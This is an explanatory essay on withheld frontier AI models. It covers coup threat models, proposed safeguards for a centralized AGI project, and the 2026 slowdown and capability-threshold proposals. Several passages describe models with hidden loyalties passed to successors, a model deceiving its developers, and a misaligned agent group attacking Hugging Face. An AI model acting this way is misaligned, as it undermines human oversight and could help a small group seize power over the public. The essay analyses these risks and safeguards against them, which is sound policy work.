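Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could help a small group seize a country. Anyone attempting this today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the group might no longer need them.

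"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him personally, or a company executive could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the military later adopts. Since models help build their successors, the loyalty could spread to later generations. A small group could also gain an advantage by having sole access to a model far better than anyone else at hacking, planning and designing weapons. A lasting policy of withholding the best models from the public creates that kind of exclusive access, and it leaves fewer outsiders to look for hidden loyalties.

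A company with the best model can also use it to stay ahead. In June, AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while restricting others who tried to do the same. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a company that wants AI development to slow down should bar its own staff from using its best model. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gain a great deal of power this way before governments noticed, and they say the concern would remain if a government took over the project.

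Howard would rather open the technology to everyone. That would weaken any single holder's advantage, but it would also give criminals whatever dangerous abilities the model had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead recommend sharing access among several independent institutions, checking models for hidden loyalties, and training them to refuse to help with a coup. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. Two-tier development could meet these conditions if the vetted users included Congress, the courts and rival companies. The conditions would be harder to meet in a merged national project, because it would replace the competing developers with one.

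For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features to make a merged project safer. She takes no position on whether the project should exist. The most important feature is a board of technical experts to which Congress would give legal power to approve or reject the training of a new model or an expansion of its permissions. The project would have to stop at set checkpoints until staff had made a convincing case that it was safe to continue, and both junior staff and leaders could call an emergency halt.

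She would also create a team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and a dissent channel required to resolve complaints as well as record them. A representative would speak for the complainant, who could stay anonymous. Another division would prepare for crises such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a US system for sending critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

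These safeguards would work better against accidents than against a coup. An engineer who discovers that a model is deceiving its developers can use the dissent channel, and the project's leaders have good reason to listen. If the leaders plan to misuse the model, they may try to replace or ignore the board, and secrecy would help them. The engineer would then need a protected way to reach Congress or a court. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends stronger whistleblower protections, but nobody has tested any of these measures on an AI project.

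### Gradual release or holding back

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, makes the standard case for releasing models gradually. People learn what AI can do by using it, governments have time to regulate, and developers can correct mistakes while the stakes are still low. OpenAI wanted to avoid society having only one chance to get a powerful system right.

If a company releases every model six months late, the public still gets the same models in the same order, so the capabilities available to the public can still rise gradually. A large jump happens when the company stops releasing models and then starts again, or when a theft or a rival's release suddenly ends the delay. On the current trend, a 12-month gap would end in an eightfold jump in the length of tasks that public models can complete.

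The withheld model can also affect people who have never used it. It might help its developer take over an industry or attack an outside company, as at Hugging Face. People would have to deal with these effects without the experience that OpenAI thought would prepare them.

The case for withholding a model is strongest when a single mistake could do great and irreversible harm, for example by helping someone engineer a virus. In 2023, OpenAI already expected to become more cautious as its systems grew more powerful. A developer can also give a warning without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

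Briefly withholding a model's hacking ability makes sense because software companies can use the warning to repair flaws. Gradual release is more useful for changes in jobs, schools and businesses, because people have to use the technology to work out how to adapt. Fable 5, with its blocked subjects, was an attempt to follow both policies at once.

### Slowing the withheld model itself

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His other main reason for wanting a slowdown was the Hugging Face attack. Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm* quotes him as saying that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents "could have caused catastrophic damage".

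In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and rules to pace progress at the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government could block models it judged unsafe. The article does not specify whether officials could also block internal use. If they could not, a developer could keep using a dangerous model after officials had blocked its release.

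Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model internally to help build the next one, so that people could study the model before it influenced its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic's wait could grow over time.

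In effect, the wait would create another tier inside the company, with the research staff using an older model than the safety staff. The size of the gap between them would depend on the pace of progress. This table uses Epoch AI's 15 points a year and, as an illustration, the 1.9-fold speedup that METR measured at Anthropic:

| Wait | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 1.9 times that pace |
|---|---|---|
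| 14 days | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 60 days | 2.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 90 days | 3.7 points | 7.0 points |

Anthropic released three models between July and October, or roughly one every 40 days. If its researchers had to wait 14 days for each new model, they would get it well before the next one was ready, but with a 60-day wait they would always be one or two models behind. The longer wait would slow research much more, but it would also give companies more reason to look for loopholes, such as using checkpoints of a model still in training or describing a substantial improvement as a minor update. The law would therefore need to define a new model carefully.

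Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The training delay slows work on the withheld model, but the capability gap between Anthropic's public and unreleased models will still grow if the unreleased ones keep improving during the release pause.

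OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and those limits could change as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

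OpenAI suggests setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The usual formula is:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Lower perplexity is better. A model with an average loss of 2.2 has a perplexity of 9.0, and one with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of 7.4. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure. If other companies also published theirs, outsiders could follow the improvement of withheld models without using them. The companies would need to test on the same text and make sure no model had already trained on it. Perplexity could also miss improvements from later training, such as those in GLM-5.3, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

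thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that companies would obey its spirit, since a company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The writer Dave Karpf had already objected to Anthropic's role in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race.

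David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made his main criticisms before the November essay. In August he attacked a proposed industry regulator, which he said Amodei supported, as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China got ahead. Slow approvals could also create a withheld tier of models by accident, because companies would keep using their new models internally while customers waited.

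In September, Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily if they thought their unreleased models were so dangerous. In a post reported by Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he argued that they had commercial reasons to do so, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a company could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. The first reason is weaker for a withheld model because it has no customers. Liability might still matter if the model harmed an outsider, but the victim would first have to find out whose model it was.

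Both companies have since done some of what Sacks asked. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These voluntary steps do not bind competitors, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.
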